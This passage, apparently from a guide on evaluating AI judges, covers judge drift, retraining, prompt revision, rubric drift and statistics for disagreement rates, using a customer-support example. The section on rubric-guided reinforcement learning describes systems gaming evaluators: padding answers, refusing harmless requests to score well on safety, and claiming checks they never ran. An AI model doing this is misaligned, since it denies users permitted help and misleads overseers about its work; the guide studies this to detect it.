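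They trained judges from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B), using answers from only the older or only the newer models. There were three training recipes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge model imitated GPT-4o's correct verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones. The last recipe combined the two. Each judge then graded old and new answers to questions that were not in its training data. These are the results for Mistral-24B with DPO on DeepScaleR:

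| | Accuracy on old answers | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on old answers | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Judge trained on new answers | 66.30% | 69.73% |

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on old answers switches to grading new ones, here −3.20 points. RefreshAdvantage is the gain in accuracy on new answers from training the judge on new answers instead of old ones, here +4.37. BackCompatibility is the effect of that same change in training data on accuracy for old answers, here −2.26. The next table gives the range and average of each measure across all the trained judges, calculated from the published accuracies.

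| | DeepScaleR, three base models | MMLU-Pro, two base models |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 (average −3.6) | −1.8 to −0.1 (average −0.9) |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 (average +4.1) | +1.3 to +4.4 (average +2.7) |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 (average −1.1) | −0.2 to +1.4 (average +0.7) |

Judges trained on old answers always did worse on new ones, while judges trained on new answers lost little or nothing on old ones. So a team can usually retrain its judge on recent outputs and still use it to grade old ones. Mistral-24B is a partial exception, since it lost 1.6 to 2.9 points on old DeepScaleR answers under every recipe. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a single difference has a sampling error of up to about three points.

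The negative FutureProof figures don't prove that old training data caused the drop. Before any training, the base models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the new DeepScaleR answers. The average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as for the trained judges. The questions were the same, so a stronger model's wrong answers are probably harder to recognise. The base models were poor judges, scoring between 28% and 41%, but the result suggests that an untrained evaluator can also lose accuracy as the systems it grades improve. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence for retraining because it compares two judges on the same new answers.

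FutureProof can also improve without the judge becoming more accurate. Singh and colleagues continued training the old DPO judges on new answers. For Ministral-8B, FutureProof rose from −1.6 to −0.4 because accuracy on old answers fell by 1.1 points, while accuracy on new answers didn't improve. A team should therefore check both accuracies as well as the difference.

Unfamiliar questions often caused a larger loss than unfamiliar answers. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 trained judges did worse on new questions than on fresh answers to questions from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained base models differed by at most 1.7 points between the two groups, so training caused most of the gap. A support team that trains a judge on refund and password questions should expect a similar loss when customers start asking about a new product.

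### Revising the prompt as cases change

*PromptOps* defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the cases change. It tests whether repeatedly revising the judge prompt can restore that agreement. The judge model scored 500 turns from online-shop conversations in sequence, on a scale from 1 to 5. After items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, software could rewrite the prompt or choose new worked examples, using the human scores for earlier items. The researchers abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after item 214.

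The table compares two revision methods with the original prompt, for GPT-5.4-nano on one of the three kinds of stream. Each figure is the median change in average error over three runs.

| Items | Rewriting the rubric | Rewriting the prompt, then choosing examples |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 55% lower | 57% lower |
| 215–265, just after it | 78% higher | 14% lower |
| 266–417, after the next revision | 106% higher | 24% lower |
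| 418–500, after the last revision | 36% lower | 19% lower |

Rewriting the rubric more than halved the error on familiar cases, but after the shift the revised prompt was much worse than the original. The original prompt did not drift here, and its average error, calculated from the published percentages, fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.6 after the shift. The increase in error came from the revisions, which had probably fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier cases, although the researchers say their experiments don't establish this.

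The revision after item 265 didn't help, possibly because of how the software chose between candidate rubrics. By default, it wrote them from the newest batch of cases but tested them on the previous batch. After item 265, the test batch was items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the software selected rubrics that suited the old cases. A team that revises its prompt after a change should test the candidates on recent cases too.

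By the end of the streams, all 12 combinations of method and judge model again had lower errors than the original prompt, though most had not returned to their level before the shift. No method was best everywhere. Revising sooner helped in a smaller experiment on another kind of stream. When the software rewrote the rubric each time the average error over the last 20 cases reached 0.4, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But triggering revisions this way requires an immediate human score for every case, which was available in the experiment but wouldn't be available to a support team.

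*PromptOps* also repeats a warning from earlier work that revising a prompt can fix new failures but break cases the judge used to handle well. The study gives no figures for this. Its software tested candidate prompts on some earlier cases to choose between them, but the published errors for each prompt cover only the cases that arrived after it. Those errors do show that a revision fitted to earlier cases can fail on later ones. A team should test every revised prompt on both earlier and later cases. Each revision also creates a new evaluator version, so one stream of 500 items could contain scores from seven versions.

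### Evaluators used for training

Developers also use evaluators to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the system writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. If the evaluator wrongly passes a certain kind of bad answer, the system will learn to produce more of it. The evaluator's accuracy then falls even though nobody has changed it.

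*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several ways a system can meet a criterion's wording but miss its purpose. It may write longer answers with little extra content to score well on completeness, or refuse harmless requests to score well on safety. It may also repeat the rubric's words, such as by claiming "I have ensured safety" without checking anything. A support assistant trained on the rubric in this example might end every reply with "Your next step is to contact us if you have further questions".

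Shan and Shao propose measuring drift for each criterion on a fixed set of responses:

drift at step t = 1 − correlation(scores at step t, original scores)

Suppose the evaluator originally ranked five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and now ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.8, so the drift, which is one minus the correlation, is 0.2. The team sets an alarm limit relative to the correlation it measured at the start. When drift exceeds the limit, the team generates a new rubric or has people review the scores. Shan and Shao state that the measure still needs empirical validation.

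This measure is useful when the judge model or the rubric changes during training. With a pinned evaluator, it stays near zero even if the system exploits the criteria, because the evaluator gives the fixed responses the same scores each time. Like any correlation, it also misses a constant shift in harshness. The team should therefore also record the average difference in scores, and have people score recent answers to check whether the system is exploiting the rubric. Shan and Shao themselves suggest looking for a gap between rubric scores and human preferences.

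### Criteria that change with the system

Developers can also replace criteria as the system learns to meet them. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which improves an AI agent by rewriting its harness (the prompts, tools and memory around the language model). In each round, a language model turns recurring faults in failed runs into criteria. A judge that can't see whether a run succeeded then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Fixed rules determine what happens to the criterion.

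| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reject a new criterion | It is not applicable in over 80% of runs, or no failed run violates it, or over 90% of all runs and of successful runs violate it |
| Make it active | Its predictive value is above zero |
| Make it dormant | Fewer than 5% of runs violate it for three rounds, or it becomes steadily less applicable over three rounds |
| Reactivate it | At least 15% of runs violate it |
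| Retire it | A new criterion goes four rounds without a violation, an active one has a predictive value below 0.10 for three rounds, or a dormant one stays dormant for four |

A criterion's predictive value is the failure rate among runs that violate it, minus the failure rate among all runs to which it applies. If those rates are 75% and 50%, the predictive value is 0.25. Up to ten active criteria, chosen by a cautious estimate of how well they identify current failures, guide the next changes to the harness.

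Chen and colleagues tested the result on tasks the agent hadn't encountered during development. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the language model, the average score over five kinds of task was 53.7% with changing criteria, 44.4% when the first criteria stayed in place throughout, and 45.8% without any criteria. They conclude that an outdated rubric can do harm, but with 337 test tasks, the 1.4-point gap between fixed criteria and no criteria could easily be chance. The nine-point advantage of changing criteria over fixed ones is more convincing.

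Those scores are comparable because they come from the benchmark's own task results and were always calculated the same way. Scores against the active criteria would not have been comparable. Suppose a support rubric has ten criteria, and replies meet each one 70% of the time. The assistant then improves to 98% on five of them, which raises the average over all ten to 84%. The team makes those five dormant and adds five harder ones, which replies meet 42% of the time. The average over the active criteria is now 56%, 14 points lower than before the assistant improved.

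A team can avoid this by using changing criteria to find faults and a fixed rubric version to track progress. To chart scores from the changing criteria, it would have to re-anchor the evaluator and rescore old replies after every change, as it does when people change the rubric.

### Refreshing the frozen set

To find out whether the evaluator still works on current replies, the support team needs new human scores. It could collect them every quarter, and again soon after each major change to the assistant, in these steps:

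1. Draw 300 replies at random from the last four weeks, with the customers' messages and the policies in force. Assign 100 at random to the tuning set and 200 to a new block of the frozen set.
2. Mix in 50 replies from the old block without marking them, and have two specialists score everything blind. If they grade the old replies differently from before, their own standard may have moved.
3. Run the pinned evaluator on the old and new blocks on the same day.
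4. Compare its errors on the two blocks, separately for good and bad replies.
5. Freeze the new block alongside the old one, and raise the version number of the frozen set.

Here is a possible result in July:

| | January block | July block |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists pass | 140 of 200 (70%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| Evaluator passes | 148 of 200 (74%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Good replies wrongly failed | 10 of 140 (7%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
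| Bad replies wrongly passed | 18 of 60 (30%) | 30 of 56 (54%) |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 20% |

The evaluator's pass rate for the assistant has risen by eight points, but the specialists' pass rate has risen by only two. The six-point rise in disagreement could be chance, because its sampling error is about seven points. The share of bad replies that the evaluator passes rose by 24 points, with a sampling error of about 17, which is much clearer evidence of a problem. If the evaluator still gives the January replies their old grades, a silent change in the judge model is unlikely to be the cause.

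The team should also compare how often the specialists disagreed with each other on each block. If they disagreed more on the July replies, those replies are harder to grade, and the rubric may need clearer wording. The mix of good and bad replies can also change the disagreement rate, as the next section explains.

The team should report the 14% and 20% rates separately, because a combined rate of 17% would describe neither period and could change whenever the team added a block. Each block also provides the error rates for correcting pass rates from its own period. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects July's observed pass rate of 82% to 72% using July's error rates, but to 83% using January's.

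The team can then tune the prompt with the 100 recent replies it set aside and run the chosen version on both blocks. Suppose disagreement falls from 20% to 13% on the July block but rises from 14% to 19% on the January block. The new prompt may be good enough for current replies, since the old assistant no longer writes any. But it would be a poor choice for rescoring January's replies, and it could cause problems if the developers had to bring the old assistant back. It is worth some extra tuning to find a prompt that does well on both blocks.

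When the rubric's meaning changes, the specialists have to score every block again, so each new block adds to that work. After two years of quarterly refreshes, the frozen set would hold 1,800 replies. The team could keep the original block and the two most recent ones in regular use and archive the rest with their scores.

### Placing blocks on one scale

Designers of school tests use statistical linking to compare results from different sets of questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that linking needs shared reference points, which AI benchmarks can easily provide because the same models can answer every question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of test items to define a difficulty scale and later places new items on it. It estimates difficulty with a Rasch model, which is related to, but simpler than, the model that separates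 graders' severity from the quality of the work.

In principle, the support team could link its two blocks in the same way, with evaluators in place of the models that take the test. Suppose the current evaluator agrees with the specialists on 86% of the January block and 80% of the July block. Its log-odds of agreement fall from 1.82 to 1.39, so the July block is 0.43 harder. If another evaluator agrees with the specialists on 85% of the July block, its log-odds there are 1.73. Adding 0.43 gives 2.16, so the team would expect it to reach about 90% on the January block.

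This estimate assumes that the July block is harder by the same amount for every evaluator, but Singh and colleagues' results contradict that. The new answers were harder for the Mistral-24B judge trained on old answers and easier for the judge trained on new answers, so no single difficulty figure can describe both.

Running each evaluator on both blocks avoids the assumption and costs less than a dollar at the price used earlier. The team needs linking only for an evaluator it can no longer run, such as one whose provider has retired the judge model.

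## When a falling disagreement rate shows a better evaluator

After each quarterly check, the support team can plot how often the evaluator's grade differs from the specialists' grade. If that rate falls from 14% to 10%, the evaluator may have improved.

An evaluator's rate of disagreement with people is sensible to track because it compares the evaluator with those whose judgement it should reproduce. The team measures it directly instead of relying on impressions, and a manager can understand without statistics that one grade in seven differs from a specialist's. Somebody can also read the specific reply behind each disagreement.

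The disagreement rate depends on the cases and the human scores as well as on the evaluator. A fall shows improvement only if the team draws cases at random in both periods and specialists score them without seeing the evaluator's grade. The rubric version, the mix of cases and the specialists' standard also have to stay the same. If the evaluator version hasn't changed and it still gives the frozen set the same grades as before, the evaluator hasn't improved, and the fall must come from the cases, the human scores or chance.

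### Easier cases

In this example, the evaluator disagrees with the specialists on 5% of easy replies and 25% of hard ones in both quarters. Only the share of hard replies changes, perhaps because the company has simplified its refund policy.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard replies | 45% | 25% |
| Disagreement on easy replies | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement on hard replies | 25% | 25% |
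| Overall disagreement | 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 25% = 14% | 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10% |

The team can remove this effect by applying the second quarter's error rates to the first quarter's mix, which gives 14% again. This works only if the definition of "hard" stays fixed, so question type is a good basis for it. If the team called a reply hard whenever the evaluator was unsure, replies would move between the groups as the evaluator became more confident.

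Agreement varies between kinds of case. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge model's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average of three human raters on image-generation tasks, but at only 0.156 on inventing acronyms. A team that pooled the two would see agreement rise whenever image tasks became more common. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, three people labeled 200 responses to each of five kinds of prompt. Agreement was lowest on prompts whose purpose was hidden, both among the people and between the people and the judge models.

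### Reviewers who see the evaluator's grade

Many review tools show the evaluator's grade next to the reply and ask a specialist to confirm or change it. Suppose the specialists would disagree with the evaluator on 14% of replies if they graded without seeing its grade. If they accept the displayed grade in two of every seven of those cases, the measured disagreement rate is 10%.

Real reviewers can shift much further than that. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people labelled 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others worked without suggestions.

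| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (average F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes. GPT-4's labels were identical throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people checking it. Telling them the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the other groups and took no less time, so they weren't clicking through carelessly.

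The second row of the table is a particular problem for anyone who measures a human ceiling. When all the reviewers see the same grade, they agree more with one another as well as with the evaluator. The ceiling rises along with the agreement figure, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem.

Experts also seem to agree with a model more when they see its suggestions, though the evidence is thin. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 alone and 0.72 with suggestions. Agreement rose for all four, but the increase ranged from 3 to 55 points, and some of that variation must come from differences between the interviews. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked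 more than twice as fast with suggestions, which explains why companies like to provide them.

Suggestions can also make human labels better. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels were more accurate and more consistent than those who didn't. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions, a share that stayed steady over time, and corrected many of the model's errors. A team that needs good labels quickly may therefore want to show suggestions, but it can't use those labels to measure how well the evaluator agrees with people.

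The evaluator also needs to grade without seeing earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that added a randomly chosen low score to the judge model's prompt, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation, and concludes that such scores compromise the judge's independence. If the support evaluator's prompt included a specialist's earlier verdict on a reply, the evaluator would agree with the specialist more often without assessing the reply itself any better.

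### Checking the wrong cases

Tuning the evaluator's prompt on the same cases used to check it also lowers the disagreement rate. If a team tests ten equally good prompts on 200 replies and keeps the one with the lowest rate, the rate can fall from 14% to about 10% by chance (see the section on the frozen set). A fresh sample will show whether the improvement is real, because the team can't have fitted the prompt to replies it hadn't seen.

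Teams with little reviewing time may check only some kinds of reply, such as those the evaluator passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) recommends a similar approach for finding rare correct solutions, in which people review only the candidates that a judge model accepts. It also requires a limit on wrong rejections, and a support team that omits this limit can badly misread its results. The next table compares the original evaluator with a stricter one on the same 200 replies.

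| | Original evaluator | Stricter evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Replies passed | 148 | 120 |
| Bad replies among them | 18 (12%) | 12 (10%) |
| Replies failed | 52 | 80 |
| Good replies among them | 10 (19%) | 32 (40%) |
| Overall disagreement | 14% | 22% |

Reviewers who see only the passed replies would report that the error rate had fallen from 12% to 10%. The stricter evaluator makes far more mistakes, but nearly all the additional ones come from failing good replies, and nobody reviews the replies it fails.

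Reviewing only flagged replies has the same weakness. In *Transect* (2026), a system for inspecting evaluations of AI agents, the spot-check rate counts only reviews of randomly chosen cases. According to its documentation, a low rate of changed labels doesn't establish a low error rate, since some proposed changes may have fallen short of the confidence needed to apply them. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark on detecting money laundering, had people rate 28 model outputs, one for each combination of seven models and four outcomes. The paper states that these ratings can't be used to estimate how often people and the judge disagree.

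A team can still give difficult replies more attention if it also samples the rest and weights each group by its share of normal use. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that sampling answers by the model's stated confidence estimated its overall accuracy with little bias, even though that confidence was poorly calibrated.

Correcting human scores can produce a false improvement too. Suppose a supervisor rereads only the 28 replies on which the evaluator and the specialists disagreed, and decides that the evaluator was right on eight of them. Changing those eight scores lowers the rate to 10%. On pass/fail grades, this procedure can never raise the rate, because every corrected score removes a disagreement. It also misses the replies that the evaluator and the specialists both got wrong, so the supervisor should also reread a random sample of the replies on which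 they agreed.

### A rubric that is easier to agree on

Suppose four of the 14 points of disagreement come from the criterion that a reply must tell the customer what to do next. Specialists and the evaluator often differ on whether a vague instruction is enough. The managers could change the criterion to "contains a sentence about the next step". The rate might then fall to 10%, and the specialists would also agree more with each other, but a reply that tells a customer to "proceed as appropriate" would now pass.

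If a team reduces disagreement by simplifying the rubric in a way that changes its meaning, it should start a new series, as the section on changing the rubric explains. The change is easier to miss when it happens over several small edits that each look like a matter of wording. Making a rubric easier to apply can also be an improvement, for example when it clarifies an ambiguous criterion. To check, specialists can read 50 replies without the rubric and say whether they would be happy to send each one. If the simpler rubric matches those judgements less well than the old one did, the team has gained agreement by measuring something less useful.

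*Agreement Without Alignment* had an outside standard of this kind, because experts had scored its news summaries before anyone edited the rubric. Rewriting the rubric clauses that judge models disagreed on most raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that handles several graders. Their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 on Kendall's tau (interval −0.037 to 0.021). Someone who saw only the first figure would have thought the new rubric was better.

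### Human scores that move

In the original table of 200 replies, the evaluator wrongly passed 18 and wrongly failed 10. Suppose the specialists become more lenient and pass eight of those 18. Disagreement falls to 20 replies, or 10%, and the evaluator's bias falls from +4 points to zero, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. The specialists could become more lenient gradually if they read the evaluator's grades every day in their other work, even if they never see those grades during the check.

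The disagreement rate can also fall because the team changes how it collects scores. Suppose that on 10% of replies the evaluator differs from the verdict reached after a full discussion, and that a specialist working alone misjudges 5% of replies, independently of the evaluator. The evaluator then disagrees with that specialist on 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of replies. If the team switches from single scores to fully discussed ones, the rate drops to 10% without any change in the evaluator. The new figure is more accurate, but it can't be compared with the old one.

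Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas shows how an evaluator can come closer to people's recorded scores without producing better results. In the study, 63 researchers gave 7,938 ratings, scoring seven ideas in each of two rounds on eight criteria and overall quality. Zhang and colleagues fitted their evaluator to the first round. On held-out ideas, its prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all the criteria equally. Some of that gap may come from the different scales, since people rated the criteria out of three or four and overall quality out of ten.

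The fitted evaluator then chose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues corrected for how each person's rating of one repeated idea had changed (see the section on re-anchoring). Some AI-generated ideas had appeared in both rounds, which could have hidden a real gain. Without those ideas, the raw gain rose to 0.57 points, but the correction reduced it to 0.12, a difference that chance could easily explain.

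The study is weaker evidence that people's standards moved in one direction. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.12). The study shows more clearly that individual ratings were unstable. Test-retest reliability was 0.59 (interval 0.35 to 0.76), and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The weight people gave each criterion did not clearly change between rounds.

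A support team should therefore not treat every changed score on an old reply as a change of standard. The study's correction was noisy because it relied on one repeated idea per person. The support team mixes 50 old replies into each quarterly check, which gives it a much better chance of telling a general shift from ordinary inconsistency.

### Testing the trend

Even when every condition holds, a fall from 28 disagreements in one sample of 200 to 20 in another is weak evidence. If the true rate were the same in both periods, the best estimate of it would be 48/400, or 12%. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.12 × 0.88 × 2/200), or 3.25 percentage points, so

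z = 4 / 3.25 = 1.23

A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about two.

The number of cases needed in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

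Reliably detecting a fall in the disagreement rate from 14% to 10% takes about 1,030 cases per period, or 2,060 human-scored replies in all. With 200 per period, the team would detect a real improvement of this size less than a quarter of the time. A run of falling rates can also happen by chance. Even if nothing changes, four quarterly rates will each be lower than the last about one time in 24.

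Comparing two evaluator versions on the same replies usually takes far fewer cases. The difficulty of the replies and the strictness of the specialists are the same for both versions, and the team can use McNemar's test, described in the section on changing the rubric. Suppose the new version corrects ten of the old one's errors and makes two new ones. Disagreement falls from 28 to 20 replies, as before, but a split at least as uneven as ten to two would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

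The advantage depends on how similar the two versions' errors are. If the new version corrects 24 errors and makes 16 new ones, the rate falls by the same four points, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The number of cases needed is approximately 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)², where *d* is the share of replies that exactly one version grades correctly.

| Replies that exactly one version grades correctly | Human-scored cases needed to detect a four-point fall |
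|---|---|
| 6% | about 290 |
| 10% | about 490 |
| 20% | about 980 |

Even in the last row, the team needs less than half as many human scores as it would for two separate samples. These calculations assume that the replies are independent. If several come from one conversation, the team should resample whole conversations, as described in the section on the frozen set.

The team can use the same idea to investigate a fall between quarters, by running the old evaluator version on the new quarter's replies and comparing its grades with the same specialists' scores. If the old version also disagrees on about 10% of them, the new version isn't the reason for the fall. This works whether the replies became easier or the specialists changed, because either would affect both versions. It fails if the specialists saw the new version's grades or the team tuned the new version on those replies, because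 either would favour the new version.

### What agreement leaves untested

If 3% of the support assistant's replies state the wrong refund deadline, an evaluator that misses all of them loses only three percentage points of agreement. Its disagreement rate could fall as it improves on other replies, even if it still misses the error that costs customers the most money.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judge models react to the right changes. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim go too far, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins or by deleting the word "may". Other edits changed only the layout, word order or formality. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers kept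 only the edits that most of the labellers judged to have had the intended effect.

A judge's invariance is the share of neutral edits after which its verdict stays the same, and its sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which its verdict changes. Seven judge models averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.56, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.09. Sensitivity was lowest, at 0.21, for edits that deleted a hedge such as "may".

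The high invariance is partly by design, because the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of neutral edits left its verdict unchanged. The important finding is that little sensitivity remained at that setting. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, so consistency alone doesn't show whether a judge responds to the right things. The study covered only one kind of judgement and mostly small models. Some judges may also have detected a change but used too coarse a scale to show it.

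Chen and colleagues also tested how often a program could pick the preferred answer in public test sets by looking only at surface features such as length and punctuation. Across four sets of paired answers, it was right between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for human votes on MT-Bench. A judge model could therefore match some of those votes without understanding the answers, though people may also truly prefer answers of a certain length.

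Their conclusion that high agreement is not evidence of valid evaluation is too strong when specialists score a random sample of real replies blind. In that case, 90% agreement does limit how often the evaluator can be wrong by the specialists' standard. But agreement on today's replies can't show what will happen if a rare error becomes common, as one did with the July assistant in the previous section.

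A support team can run a small version of this test. It takes 50 good replies, changes the refund deadline in each, and has a specialist confirm that the edited reply should now fail. It also makes 50 neutral edits, such as turning a paragraph into a list. If the old evaluator catches 15 of the wrong deadlines and the new one catches 35, and the neutral edits rarely change either one's verdict, the new version is clearly better at this task, even though the overall disagreement rate might hardly move.

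### What a rising rate can mean

A rising disagreement rate can mean that the judge model has become worse or that the cases have become harder. It can also result from better measurement. A team that stops showing reviewers the evaluator's grade should expect disagreement to rise, because the earlier figure was too low.

The specialists may also have corrected their own standard. Suppose both they and the evaluator had been passing replies that quoted an expired refund policy. After training, the specialists fail those replies, but the evaluator still passes them. Disagreement rises even though the evaluator grades exactly as before and the human scores are more accurate. The team should update the evaluator's examples rather than return to the old standard.

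Human labels are sometimes wrong when the evaluator is right. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that human graders had labelled as faithful to the source but in which all five judge models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences from four benchmarks and found that 61 of them (78%) contained something the source didn't support. People who grade a whole summary can easily overlook one bad sentence. All five judges agreed against the human label in these cases, so people will be wrong much less often in ordinary disagreements. Still, a better evaluator can raise the disagreement rate if it catches errors that the specialists miss.

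To find out who is right, a third specialist can review the disputed replies, and some on which the two agreed, without knowing which grades came from the evaluator. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to false accusations, groups disagreements by cause and keeps the raw human labels so that researchers can test later judges against them. It also has people relabel the affected cases whenever a scoring rule changes.

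### A reporting format

The team can use one table to show everything a reader needs to interpret the rate. In this example, each quarter's sample is 200 randomly selected replies that two specialists scored blind.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric version | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluator version | 3.0.6 | 3.0.7 |
| Disagreement rate (95% interval) | 14% (9.9% to 19.5%) | 10% (6.6% to 14.9%) |
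| Previous evaluator on the same replies | not run | 10.5% |
| Signed bias | +4 points | +2 points |
| Disagreement between the two specialists | 12% | 8% |
| Easy replies | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) |
| Hard replies | 22 of 90 (24.4%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Rate at last quarter's case mix | 14% | 13.7% |
| Wrong policy statements passed | 5 | 5 |

The overall disagreement rate fell by four points, but this table shows no sign that the evaluator improved. With last quarter's mix of easy and hard replies, the rate would have been almost the same. The previous evaluator does about as well on the new replies, and the specialists also disagree with each other less often, as one would expect if the replies had become easier.

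The rate at which human annotators agree with one another also indicates how much a judge can still improve. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful patterns in AI conversations, a judge model agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. With only 90 comparisons between annotators, that two-point gap is well within sampling error, so a further rise in agreement would be weak evidence that the judge had improved.

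The signed bias and the count of serious errors matter because one evaluator can do much more harm than another with the same disagreement rate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a judge model to detect whether another model had mentioned a factor in its reasoning. The chosen judge was right 84% of the time, while two others reached 90%. The researchers considered this acceptable because the judge's errors mostly led them to miss hidden biases rather than report false ones. For the support team, a reply that states the wrong refund deadline is much worse than one with an awkward next step. If the evaluator made five serious errors in each quarter, the team would have more reason to improve it than to celebrate the four-point fall in disagreement.
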